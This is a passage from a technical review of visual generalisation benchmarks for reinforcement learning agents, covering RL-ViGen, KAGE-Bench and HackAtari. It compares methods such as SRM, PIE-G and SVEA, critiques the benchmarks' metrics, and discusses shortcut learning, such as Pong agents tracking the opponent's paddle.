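SRM, short for spectrum random masking, dates from 2022. It relies on the fact that any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns carry gradual changes, such as a sky that fades towards the horizon, and high-frequency patterns carry edges and fine texture. SRM replaces a random selection of these patterns with those of a noise image Z:

F(o′) = M · F(o) + (1 − M) · F(Z).

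F is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into the strengths of its wave patterns, and M is a grid of ones and zeros. The altered image o′ keeps the original pattern where M is 1 and uses the noise's pattern where M is 0. Reversing the transform turns the result back into an image. A different part of the spectrum is missing each time, so the agent has to learn to act on whatever remains.

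### Which method led in each domain

The CARLA test scenes varied in rain, road wetness and light, at three levels of difficulty. SRM did best, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the scenes' large differences in frequency content, which resemble the variation in SRM's training. They suggest PIE-G did less well because its pretraining photographs contain mostly high-frequency detail, which a dark road at night lacks.

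PIE-G led in Habitat, where the rooms look much more like its pretraining photographs. It also led in Adroit, especially at the hard level. The researchers think its encoder captures the fine detail that hand tasks need.

SGQN did poorly in both first-person domains. It trains the critic to rely on a small share of the pixels, about 10 per cent in CARLA and 7 per cent in Habitat. This works well when the picture contains one robot and a background to ignore, but a driver's view doesn't contain the agent, and the relevant objects are spread across the image. In Adroit, however, SGQN was nearly the only method that kept working after large changes to the camera's position, direction and field of view. Yuan and colleagues believe that its saliency maps help it represent the shapes and relative positions of objects.

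The table gives mean returns for the other two domains. The locomotion tests change the lighting and object colours. In Robosuite, the easy level changes the background, the medium level adds a moving light and a recoloured arm, and the hard level adds a video background.

| Method | Locomotion, easy | Locomotion, hard | Robosuite, easy | Robosuite, medium | Robosuite, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
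| SVEA | 343 | 202 | 242 | 144 | 75 |
| SGQN | 332 | 131 | 257 | 146 | 142 |
| SRM | 326 | 201 | 275 | 156 | 64 |
| PIE-G | 260 | 224 | 305 | 175 | 142 |
| CURL | 253 | 80 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| DrQ-v2 | 236 | 89 | 48 | 52 | 45 |
| DrQ | 204 | 53 | 59 | 58 | 55 |

The four robust methods rank in opposite orders in the two easy tests. SVEA is first in locomotion and fourth in Robosuite, while PIE-G is the reverse. Some of the margins are too small to mean much, such as the 17 points between the top three in locomotion. The larger changes are more convincing. From easy to hard locomotion, SGQN loses 61 per cent of its score and PIE-G loses 14 per cent. In the hard version, the robot's colour is close to that of its surroundings, so its outline is harder to find. In Robosuite with a video background, SRM falls from second place to fourth and SGQN draws level with PIE-G.

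The four robust methods score higher than the other three in every column, although PIE-G beats CURL by only 7 points in easy locomotion. The order within each group is less stable. DMControl results therefore carried over to some extent, since methods designed for visual change generally beat those that were not. But the DMControl results were a poor guide to which robust method would be best in another domain.

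The explanations of each ranking are plausible, but Yuan and colleagues came up with them after seeing the results. Rain, wet roads and darkness change a driving scene in many ways besides its frequency content. An experimenter could test the frequency-based explanation of SRM's success by filtering out only the high or low frequencies of the training scene and checking whether SRM still performed best.

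### When a robust score may mean a blind policy

DrQ also kept some of its performance when the weather changed in CARLA, which is surprising for a method that only shifts its training images by a few pixels. Yuan and colleagues suspect that its policy had collapsed and produced "a single distribution of action in response to diverse image inputs". Such a policy can still earn reward on a highway, where driving steadily ahead is often right, and rain won't affect it because its actions don't depend on the image.

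Such an agent would have no generalisation gap, like the coin-game policy that always steps left. It would also look good when measured by the share of its training score it keeps. Suppose it scores 60 in both sunshine and rain, while an agent that watches the road scores 150 in sunshine and 90 in rain. The first keeps 100 per cent of its score and the second only 60 per cent, although the second drives better in both conditions.

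Yuan and colleagues call DrQ's problem entropy collapse, but low entropy alone does not make a policy blind. The total variety in an agent's actions has two parts:

H(a) = H(a | o) + I(a; o).

H(a | o) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the image, and I(a; o) measures how much the action depends on the image. Entropy collapse usually means that H(a | o) has become very small, but the policy may still reliably steer left at one bend and right at the next. A policy ignores the image only if I(a; o) is zero. To check DrQ, a researcher could compare the trained policy's actions across many different road scenes, or replace the image with a black frame and see whether the return falls. Without such a test, the collapse is a reasonable but unconfirmed suspicion.

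The Robosuite scores are also easy to misread, because a small drop between the easy and hard levels can mean that an agent was already doing badly at the easy level. DrQ's return falls only from 59 to 55, or 7 per cent, while PIE-G's falls by 53 per cent. DrQ-v2 and CURL lose even less, about 6 and 4 per cent. But DrQ-v2 and CURL learned the training tasks faster than the robust methods did, so they probably lost most of their skill at the first change of background. An arm without useful vision may score close to 50, but that score would have to be measured to confirm this.

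Results that give only a percentage of the training score need the same check. *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that DrQ-v2 kept 14 per cent of its training performance in altered CARLA scenes, and 97 per cent with two added techniques that normalise the network's features. A policy that ignored the images would also keep about 100 per cent. It is less likely that the agent ignored the images here, because the techniques barely slowed learning, but the returns would be better evidence than the ratio.

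### New roads and new robot arms

All the methods did badly when the road layout or the robot's body changed. In the layout test, agents trained on highways had to drive on narrow roads, in tunnels and around roundabouts. In the body test, agents trained with the Panda robot arm had to control two other arms, the KUKA IIWA and the Kinova3. The robust methods did slightly better than the others with the new arms.

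These failures are weak evidence about vision. A roundabout puts the car in situations that never arise on a highway, and an agent that has not practised tight turns may fail there even if it sees the road perfectly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the layout or the agent's body alter actions and transition probabilities as well as images.

RL-ViGen removes one difficulty from the arm test. The agent's actions specify how the hand should move, and a controller works out the joint movements, so the same command means the same thing for every arm. The arms still differ in shape, movement and appearance. To separate these effects, an experimenter could run a purely visual test by drawing the Panda as a Kinova3 while keeping the Panda's physics, then test the change in physics by drawing the Kinova3 as a Panda while keeping the Kinova3's physics.

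A useful comparison for the road test would be an agent that receives the underlying state, such as the positions of lanes and cars, instead of an image. If it also failed at roundabouts after training on highways, better visual features alone would not solve the problem. According to the main text, this test takes place in heavy rain at sunset, one of the altered conditions in the weather test, but according to the appendix, the weather is the same as in training. If the main text is right, both the layout and the appearance changed.

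The other three kinds of change come closer to the definition of a visual shift, with some exceptions. A large camera movement or a very dark scene can hide something the agent needs to see. A wet road is a visual change only if the simulator leaves the tyres' grip unchanged. The Adroit suite can change the shapes of objects, which affects how the hand should hold them.

### What the breadth costs

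Covering five domains takes a lot of computing time, and Yuan and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds per task. With five runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with about 0.72 for ten runs. Differences of ten or twenty points between the leading methods are therefore hard to interpret. The methods also differ in speed. On one locomotion task, DrQ-v2 processed 75 frames per second and SGQN processed 16, largely because SGQN computes saliency maps at every training step.

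The difficulty levels are not comparable across kinds of change. The hard level raises the colour contrast with the training scene from 0.07 to 0.14, and the largest change in the camera's field of view from 5 to 10. There is no reason to expect these steps to be equally hard for an agent, and Yuan and colleagues give no numerical scale for layouts and bodies. They also rescale scores to a range of 0 to 100 and average them across domains for each kind of change. A method's average score depends on which domains and levels the designers included.

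The Robosuite levels also change several factors at once. SRM's return falls from 275 to 156 between the easy and medium levels, but either the moving light or the arm's new colour could be responsible. Stone and colleagues found that combined distractions do more damage than their separate effects predict, which makes the cause even harder to identify. For driving, *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) separates scene, season, weather, time of day and other road users, and measures robustness according to which of these change and how many. A researcher can then test whether a policy that copes with rain and with darkness also copes with rain at night.

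In the benchmark's own trial, training agents on more kinds of visual change did not work well as a remedy for their failures. Yuan and colleagues trained DrQ-v2, SRM and SVEA on three locomotion tasks in three settings: a plain scene, one with video backgrounds, and one that also varied the camera and lighting. All three methods learned more slowly and reached lower scores as the variety increased. Agents trained in the most varied setting also did relatively poorly in the tests. They may have needed more training, since a policy that hasn't learned the task has little skill to transfer to new scenes.

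### Scores in 2026

The most extensive recent results come from Park and colleagues, who used RL-ViGen's test procedure to evaluate their planning method, VIGOR. They trained nine methods on six DMControl tasks and four Robosuite tasks, with ten seeds each. The table gives mean returns over all tasks and visual changes. For Robosuite it also gives the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so is less affected by a few very good or bad runs.

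| Method | DMControl, mean | Robosuite, mean | Robosuite, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 | 58.7 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| SVEA | 726.2 | 82.8 | 38.7 |
| SimGRL | 710.2 | 40.3 | 7.2 |
| HRSSM | 663.1 | 45.1 | 6.2 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 | 30.1 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626.1 | 41.0 | 15.7 |
| Dr. G | 623.7 | 54.0 | 3.6 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 | 1.7 |

VIGOR's mean is 3.4 per cent higher than SRM's on DMControl and 43.6 per cent higher on Robosuite, but its lead on the Robosuite interquartile mean is only 16 per cent. Most of its Robosuite score comes from two tasks, door opening and peg insertion. In further experiments with only those two, VIGOR averaged 238.3. If all four tasks count equally, its average on the other two, nut assembly and lifting, must have been about 25. Robosuite is far from solved under these visual changes, and the second-best method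 dates from 2022.

These results are more mixed on how rankings change between domains. The same three methods lead in both, in the same order, but SimGRL comes fourth on DMControl and eighth on Robosuite, where it does no better than methods not designed to handle visual change. The comparison does not include PIE-G and SGQN, which changed places most in the 2023 results.

Park and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that changed only how VIGOR altered its training images. The full method alters half of each batch strongly and the other half weakly. They compared it with one version that used only small shifts and another that overlaid photographs on every image. On two DMControl tasks, the version with small shifts reached 83 per cent of the full method's score and the version with overlays reached 48 per cent. On two Robosuite tasks the order reversed, with 47 per cent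 for small shifts and 62 per cent for overlays. Since the rest of the algorithm was the same, other differences between methods can't explain the reversal. The full method did best in both domains.

VIGOR still performs poorly when the camera rotates. Park and colleagues did not test it in CARLA, Habitat or Adroit, so their results don't show whether it would avoid SGQN's problems with first-person views.

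Zelezetsky and colleagues used a still smaller part of the suite, the door and lifting tasks in Robosuite, to test their method of adding noise to the encoder's features. On the door task, SAC reached an average reward of about 20 with the noise and 13 without it. Both figures are far below the hundreds that the best methods reached in 2023, so the two studies may have measured reward on different scales or trained agents of very different strength. The comparison between SAC with and without noise is informative, but it doesn't show how the method compares with SRM or VIGOR.

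Two studies can report different scores for a method even when they use the same code. Park and colleagues ran SRM from the RL-ViGen codebase and it averaged 91.8 on Robosuite, while its three scores in the 2023 table average 165. The newer average includes nut assembly and the older one does not, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. If SRM had scored zero on nut assembly and matched its earlier average on the other tasks, its mean would still have been about 124.

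## KAGE-Bench: changing one visual factor at a time

Some of RL-ViGen's tests change several visual factors at once, which hides the cause of a fall in score. To avoid this problem, Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It has 34 pairs of training and test conditions. In all but one pair, the two conditions differ in a single aspect of how the game looks.

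### The game and its settings

The benchmark runs on KAGE-Env, a side-scrolling platform game. The character has 500 time steps to run right over ground that rises and falls like stairs. The agent sees one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels at a time, has no memory of earlier images, and chooses among the eight combinations of left, right and jump. It earns 0.2 points for each unit of new ground. It loses 0.1 points every time step, plus 5 if it makes no horizontal progress and 10 if it presses jump. An episode succeeds if the character covers 490 units, and a perfect run covers about 500.

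Researchers control the game through 93 parameters. Some of these change the physics, such as gravity, and the benchmark holds them fixed. The 34 pairs change only the rendering, and they fall into six groups:

- agent appearance, the character's shape, colour or costume (5 pairs)
- background (10 pairs)
- distractors, which are extra figures or shapes that don't affect the game (6 pairs)
- lighting effects (3 pairs)
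- filters, which change the whole image, for example its brightness or hue (9 pairs)
- layout, which here means only the colour of the ground (1 pair)

The game can run at up to 33 million steps per second on one GPU, but training a network on it reduces the speed to about 52,000 steps per second. The full benchmark of 340 training runs took about 500 GPU-hours.

### From a policy on images to a policy on states

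Cherepanov and colleagues use a theorem to justify attributing a drop in score to the renderer. The theorem relies on three properties of each time step. The renderer draws an image o of the state s, with probability O(o | s; v) under visual configuration v. The agent chooses its action a from that image alone, with probability π(a | o). The reward and the next state depend on the state and the action, but not on the image.

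To find how likely the agent is to take action a in state s, we average over all the images the renderer might produce there:

π_v(a | s) = Σₒ O(o | s; v) π(a | o).

The result, π_v, is called the induced state policy. Suppose the character is in front of a step and should jump. In training, the renderer always draws this state the same way, and the network jumps with probability 0.9. During testing, a filter adds random noise. The network jumps with probability 0.7 on half of the noisy images and 0.1 on the other half, so its overall probability of jumping is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. The noise has the same effect on the game as replacing the agent with one that sees the state perfectly but jumps in this state only 40 per cent of the time.

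The same reasoning covers a whole episode. The starting state doesn't depend on the renderer, each action follows π_v given the current state, and the physics then determine the next state. Every sequence of states and actions is therefore as likely when the image-based agent plays under configuration v as when π_v plays with direct access to the state. Since the return depends only on that sequence,

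J(π, train) − J(π, test) = J(π_train) − J(π_test).

The two policies on the right play exactly the same game, so the gap can only come from differences in their actions. The same holds for success rate and distance, which also depend only on the sequence of states.

The theorem covers agents without memory. When a pair has several backgrounds, KAGE-Env picks one at the start of each episode. The theorem therefore applies to each background separately, and the test score is an average over them.

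The theorem rules out physics and rewards as causes, but the test image may still lack information the agent needs. One of the distractor pairs adds seven moving shapes identical to the character, and a single still image may not show which one the agent controls. A researcher could check by training an agent in the test condition. If it learns to succeed there, the necessary information is visible. The theorem also doesn't show whether the encoder or the policy head is at fault. Zelezetsky and colleagues, from the same group, investigate this by analysing the encoder's features.

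### Which changes did the most damage

The main experiments use PPO with a small convolutional network. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents with different random seeds for 25 million steps, and periodically tested each one for 128 episodes in both conditions. They recorded the best value each run reached on each measure, separately for the training and test conditions, and averaged these over runs. The last two columns of the table show the drop from training to test as a percentage of the training value.

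| Group | Success, training | Success, test | Fall in success (%) | Fall in distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8 | 11.7 |
| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5 | 20.8 |
| Layout colour | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8 | 4.0 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3 | 30.5 |
| Distractors | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| Agent appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1 | 2.4 |

For backgrounds, the fall in success is (0.90 − 0.42) / 0.90 = 53.3 per cent, or 48 percentage points.

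Dividing by the training score is useful because in some runs the agent never learned the game. All nine filter pairs start from the same training condition, yet their average training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. The 0.60 average has a standard error of 0.16, which is what six perfect runs and four complete failures would produce. A failed run scores close to zero in both conditions, so it lowers both averages but has little effect on the percentage.

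Effects varied widely within the groups. Among the distractors, figures at fixed places in the level reduced success by at most 1.4 per cent, even when they looked like the agent's character. Figures that stayed in view as the camera moved reduced it by 14 per cent when their appearance varied and 31 per cent when they matched the character. Seven moving shapes identical to the character reduced it by 92 per cent.

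A single parameter can also change many features of the image. Recolouring the ground from cyan to red reduced success by 62.8 per cent. Rotating every hue by 180 degrees, which turns cyan into red but also recolours everything else, reduced it by 98.8 per cent.

Only one pair changes both shape and colour, turning a teal circle into a pink line. Success fell by 31.3 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent when changing shape alone and 14.1 per cent when changing colour alone. If the two effects were independent, the combined fall would be about 40 per cent. Stone and colleagues found the opposite pattern with combined distractions. The KAGE-Bench result is weak evidence because it is a single comparison with standard errors of around 0.1.

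### Training on more than one background

The background pairs show how much the result depends on what the agent saw in training.

| Training background | Test background | Success, training | Success, test | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 | 92.2 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 | 18.8 |
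| Black | One of 128 pictures | 0.90 | 0.06 | 93.3 |
| One picture | Another picture | 0.94 | 0.85 | 9.6 |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 0.77 | 0.78 | −1.3 |

The five pairs with a black training background lost between 92 and 99 per cent, and the other five lost at most 19 per cent, so the average fall of 53.3 per cent is not close to the result for any pair. If the benchmark had included only those first five pairs, backgrounds would have ranked above filters.

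The clearest evidence that training diversity helps comes from the two pairs tested on purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained on black almost never succeeded on these colours, while agents trained on red, green and blue kept about four fifths of their success, even though the test colours were new to them too. More variety slowed learning in RL-ViGen's locomotion tasks, but training on three flat colours did little harm in this simpler game.

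Black may be an especially poor training background because black pixels have the value zero. They add nothing to the weighted sums in the encoder's first layer, so the agent never has to learn to offset the background. A purple background at test time then changes those sums across most of the image. The agent would then be failing because the image is unfamiliar, rather than because it learned a shortcut. None of the 34 pairs deliberately links a nuisance factor to the right action during training, so KAGE-Bench mainly tests tolerance of unfamiliar images.

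It is more surprising that training on a single picture worked so well. By default, the picture scrolls at half the speed of the foreground, so the agent sees many combinations of ground and background even in one scene. That may provide some of the variety that a flat colour lacks.

Agents trained on three pictures had no gap, but they succeeded less often on the new picture than agents trained on one (0.78 against 0.85), probably because more of their runs had failed to learn the game. Cherepanov and colleagues repeated both pairs with a skeleton as the character, and training was more reliable. Between the training pictures and the new one, success fell from 0.97 to 0.89 for agents trained on one picture and rose from 0.97 to 0.98 for those trained on three, which supports the idea that variety helps.

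In another experiment, they tested agents trained on black with a growing set of background colours, and success fell with each addition. These curves are easy to misread because every set includes black. An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes on black and none on other colours would score 45 per cent with two colours and 18 per cent with five, even though all the new colours were equally hard.

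### Distance, return and success

Agents often kept moving under a visual shift but failed to finish. When a filter removed all colour from the image, the average distance fell by 13 per cent, from 498.9 to 435.8 units, while success fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

The success threshold explains much of this difference. An agent has to cover 490 of about 500 possible units, so one that loses more than about ten steps by hesitating at ledges will fail even if it gets most of the way. "Collapse" in this benchmark can therefore describe agents that nearly finish as well as agents that make little progress. With the noise background, the success rate was about the same as without colour (0.01), but agents covered only 124 units, a difference that success rate alone would hide.

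Distance has the opposite weakness, because an agent can travel far by moving right without much skill. With random colour jitter, distance rose slightly, from 407 to 421 units, while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The changing colours may have freed some agents that would have stayed stuck in front of a step.

Wasted actions also lower the return, which fell from −9 to −603 without colour. A step without progress scores about 5.2 points less than a step forward, so losing 63 units of distance would account for roughly 330 of the 593 points. The rest would equal the penalty for about 27 unnecessary jumps. This is a rough estimate, because the best distance and the best return may come from different stages of training.

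### Comparison with policies that ignore the screen

In 25 of the 34 pairs, the trained agents' average test success was below the 59 per cent achieved by the fixed policy that holds down "right" and "jump". Failed training runs explain part of the shortfall in some pairs, but not in the worst ones, where success fell from 90 per cent or more to 1 per cent. In those pairs, the agents would have finished more often by ignoring the image and holding down the two buttons.

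However, training maximises return rather than success, and the agents had a higher return than the fixed policy (about −5,000) in every pair. Their lowest average return was −1,979. A policy that presses buttons at random averages −3,892 and never succeeds.

Under the reward settings, a character that stands still loses 5.1 points per step, or 2,550 per episode. The agents facing the noise background scored −1,979, not far above this, so they had lost most of their skill. The agents without colour scored −603 and had kept much more of it.

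A stronger baseline would be an agent trained with the same reward on blank images, as in Procgen. It might learn to run right and jump only occasionally, and so earn a higher return than any of these simple policies.

### Why recolouring helped and cropping failed

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested data augmentation on eight of the hardest pairs. One method combined PPO with cutout-colour, the random coloured rectangles that had also helped in CoinRun. All agents trained this way learned the game, with a training success of 1.00. The table compares this method with plain PPO on five of the pairs.

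| Test condition | Test success, plain PPO | Test success, with cutout-colour |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the character | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four coloured lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Maximum brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hue rotated by 180 degrees | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red ground instead of cyan | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Cutout-colour improved results on seven of the eight pairs but left large gaps. On the noise background, return rose from −1,979 to −304. On the eighth pair, the red ground, success was much lower than with plain PPO, possibly because the agents had learned to ignore unexpected patches of colour and treated the red ground as one of them.

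PPO with random cropping and resizing failed to learn the game, with a training success of about 0.01. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also failed to learn it. Cherepanov and colleagues argue that these methods disrupt the positions of objects on the screen, which the agent needs to judge distances and time its jumps. Cropping sometimes removed the character from the image.

The comparison between the two PPO variants supports this explanation because they differ mainly in how they alter the image. The other three methods provide weaker evidence because they also use different learning algorithms, which may have needed more tuning for this game. A small shift moves the character and the ledge together without changing the distance between them, and random shifts helped the winning team in the Procgen competition. In any case, cropping greatly improved SAC on DMControl, so an augmentation that helps in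 one environment may harm performance in another.

### Best checkpoints and chosen pairs

KAGE-Bench reports the best value from each run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that the maximum of several noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value, and that such results aren't comparable with scores from the end of training. KAGE-Bench's settings imply about five tests per run. If an agent's true success rate were 50 per cent at all five, and each test had 128 episodes, the best of the five scores would average about 55 per cent.

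The effect can be larger when performance changes during training. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, compares each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. The best checkpoint scored an average of 5.5 percentage points higher for one method and 13.6 for another. On a dishwasher-closing task, runs peaked at 97.0 per cent on average and ended at 27.2 per cent.

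Cherepanov and colleagues chose the maximum to find out whether an agent could cope with a shift at any point in training, and to avoid picking a checkpoint arbitrarily. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the final policy is not guaranteed to be the best one a run produced. Using the maximum strengthens the evidence for the largest failures, since even the best checkpoint did badly, but small gaps are less certain. The best training and test scores may also come from different checkpoints, in which case their difference is not the single-policy gap that the theorem describes.

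The ranking of the six groups depends on how the designers chose the pairs. They first ran a pilot with the same kind of PPO agent, then selected pairs that gave a range of mild and severe gaps. Several filters are set to the end of their range, such as maximum brightness and no colour. The vignette filter, which darkens the edges of the image, has a strength of 10, although a comment in the settings file gives the expected range as roughly 0 to 1. Changing a character from teal to pink is not a comparable change. Graded strengths, as in the Distracting Control Suite, help with this problem, but KAGE-Bench grades only a few factors, such as the number of distractors.

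Cherepanov and colleagues say that the factors may rank differently for other agents, and their cutout-colour results support this. With plain PPO, seven lookalike shapes did more damage than red ground (92 against 63 per cent), but with cutout-colour they did less (66 against 96 per cent). The benchmark also has only one game, with flat, stylised graphics and no changes of camera angle or perspective, so the size of these effects may be quite different for a robot that uses a camera.

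## HackAtari: Atari games recoloured or made simpler

HackAtari is a collection of altered Atari games from researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Some of its variations change only the picture, as all of KAGE-Bench's do, but many change the game itself, usually to make it easier. For example, an agent that has learned to cross a busy road may face the same road with every car stopped.

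### Why test on an easier game

An agent may score lower on a harder test only because the test is harder. An early study of Atari agents had this problem. Many Atari games came with alternative modes, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these as test conditions in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on the default settings of four games and tested it on nine other settings. In a version of Space Invaders where the player's shields slide from side to side, the agent averaged 259 points, while an agent trained directly on that version averaged 754.

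The second score shows that the new version was learnable, but not why the first agent did badly. Several of the modes add traffic, speed it up or hide the targets, so an agent may fail because the new mode requires a skill that it didn't need in the default game. One version of Freeway, the road-crossing game, was so hard that neither agent scored more than 0.2.

An easier test reduces this ambiguity. If people who have learned the original game do at least as well on the variation, added difficulty is unlikely to explain an agent's failure. The agent more likely relied on something that the original game supplied but the task didn't require. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) is based on this argument.

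### Editing the game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly. Instead, they run the original games in an emulator, the Arcade Learning Environment, and can read and overwrite the console's working memory during play. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' movement, and setting those to the same number makes the cars drive in line.

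Finding the right cell can take some investigation. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, cells 21 and 50. The game overwrites cell 50 at every step, so changing it has no effect, but changing cell 21 moves the paddle.

The first release had 50 variations of 16 games, and the 2025 version has more than 224 variations of 33 games. Recolourings change only how a game looks, whereas parked cars, missing enemies and new mazes change what happens in it. Swapping characters can be either kind of change. When Obelix replaces the hero of Asterix, a random player's score rises from about 219 to 2,063, so the swap must affect the points as well as the appearance.

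### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The final margin ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered a shortcut in this game by building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between them, and choose an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

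This works because the built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable signal. An agent can use either cue, or a mixture, and score equally well in training, as with the two blocks of numbers in Song and colleagues' linear control problem.

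The researchers first separated the two cues by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both SCoBots and ordinary convolutional agents fell to about the level of random play, even though the change affects only the picture and hides nothing an agent needs. SCoBots that never had the opponent in their list of objects played well in both versions.

The second test is better evidence of a shortcut, because hiding the opponent also produces an unfamiliar image. In the second test the opponent stays visible, but its paddle freezes after it returns the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit the ball back. If the ball leaves the opponent near the top of the screen and reaches the agent near the bottom, the opponent's paddle would normally have followed it down. Here the paddle stays near the top, so an agent that copies its height misses the ball.

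In the first HackAtari tests, the average score of PPO agents fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the paddle froze, compared with −20.1 for random play. PPO agents trained on the frozen version reached 18.1, so that version was no harder to learn. In the 2025 study, five of six kinds of agent also lost badly, which suggests the shortcut is common. It is not inevitable, because the score of IMPALA, a method that trains on many copies of a game at once, fell only from 9 to 6.

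### What the saliency maps missed

Saliency maps of the PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer could reasonably have concluded that the agents were tracking the ball.

The saliency maps weren't exactly wrong, since they also highlighted the opponent's paddle. But a saliency map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted pixels. For example, an agent could use the ball to time its movement and the opponent's paddle to decide where to go. Maps from ordinary games also can't show what the agent would do if the ball and the opponent's paddle separated, because they hardly ever do in those games.

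Saliency maps can therefore suggest what an agent depends on, but an experimenter has to confirm the suggestion by changing the game. They helped to expose the scoreboard shortcut in *Sonic*, but in Pong they made a flawed agent look sound. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines measurements of attention with such an experiment in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The researchers recoloured the bricks and, for comparison, recoloured the score display and the wall above so that a similar number of pixels changed. This helps to distinguish reliance on the bricks from sensitivity to any change of that size.

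### Agents and people on simpler games

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels: DQN, two refinements of DQN (MDQN and i-DQN), C51 (which predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average), PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and received no further training before the tests, which covered 32 variations of 17 games. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

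They also recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after exclusions for technical problems or inactivity.

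To compare scores across games, the researchers subtract the score R of a random player from each score M:

change = [(M_variation − R_variation) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

A value of −100 per cent means the agent does no better than random play on the variation. For PPO in Pong, M falls from 18 to −15 and R is about −20.6 in both versions, so M − R falls from about 38.6 to 5.6, a change of about −85 per cent.

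By this measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. Agents lost most of their score on most variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games. The table gives average scores on the original game and the variation.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
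|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars parked | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

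It is unclear why IMPALA did better than the others. Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of its training may have helped, and they say in the main text that it was the only agent with a more complex network. But they say in the appendix that PPO used the same style of encoder. If so, the encoder can't explain why IMPALA did better than PPO.

### Recolourings alone

Most of the variations in this study change the gameplay, so the overall averages are weak evidence of how well agents handle visual changes. Five variations in the appendix change only colours.

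| Recolouring | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, agent's boxer red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 |
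| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | – | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |

In Boxing and River Raid, every agent tested lost essentially all its skill. Their scores in recoloured River Raid were below a random player's 1,476 points. In Breakout, recolouring the bricks did little harm to most agents, but recolouring the paddle and ball was disastrous for all except IMPALA, which kept about a quarter of its score.

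The boxer's colour never varied in training, so these failures, like those of agents trained in front of a black wall, are not evidence of shortcuts.

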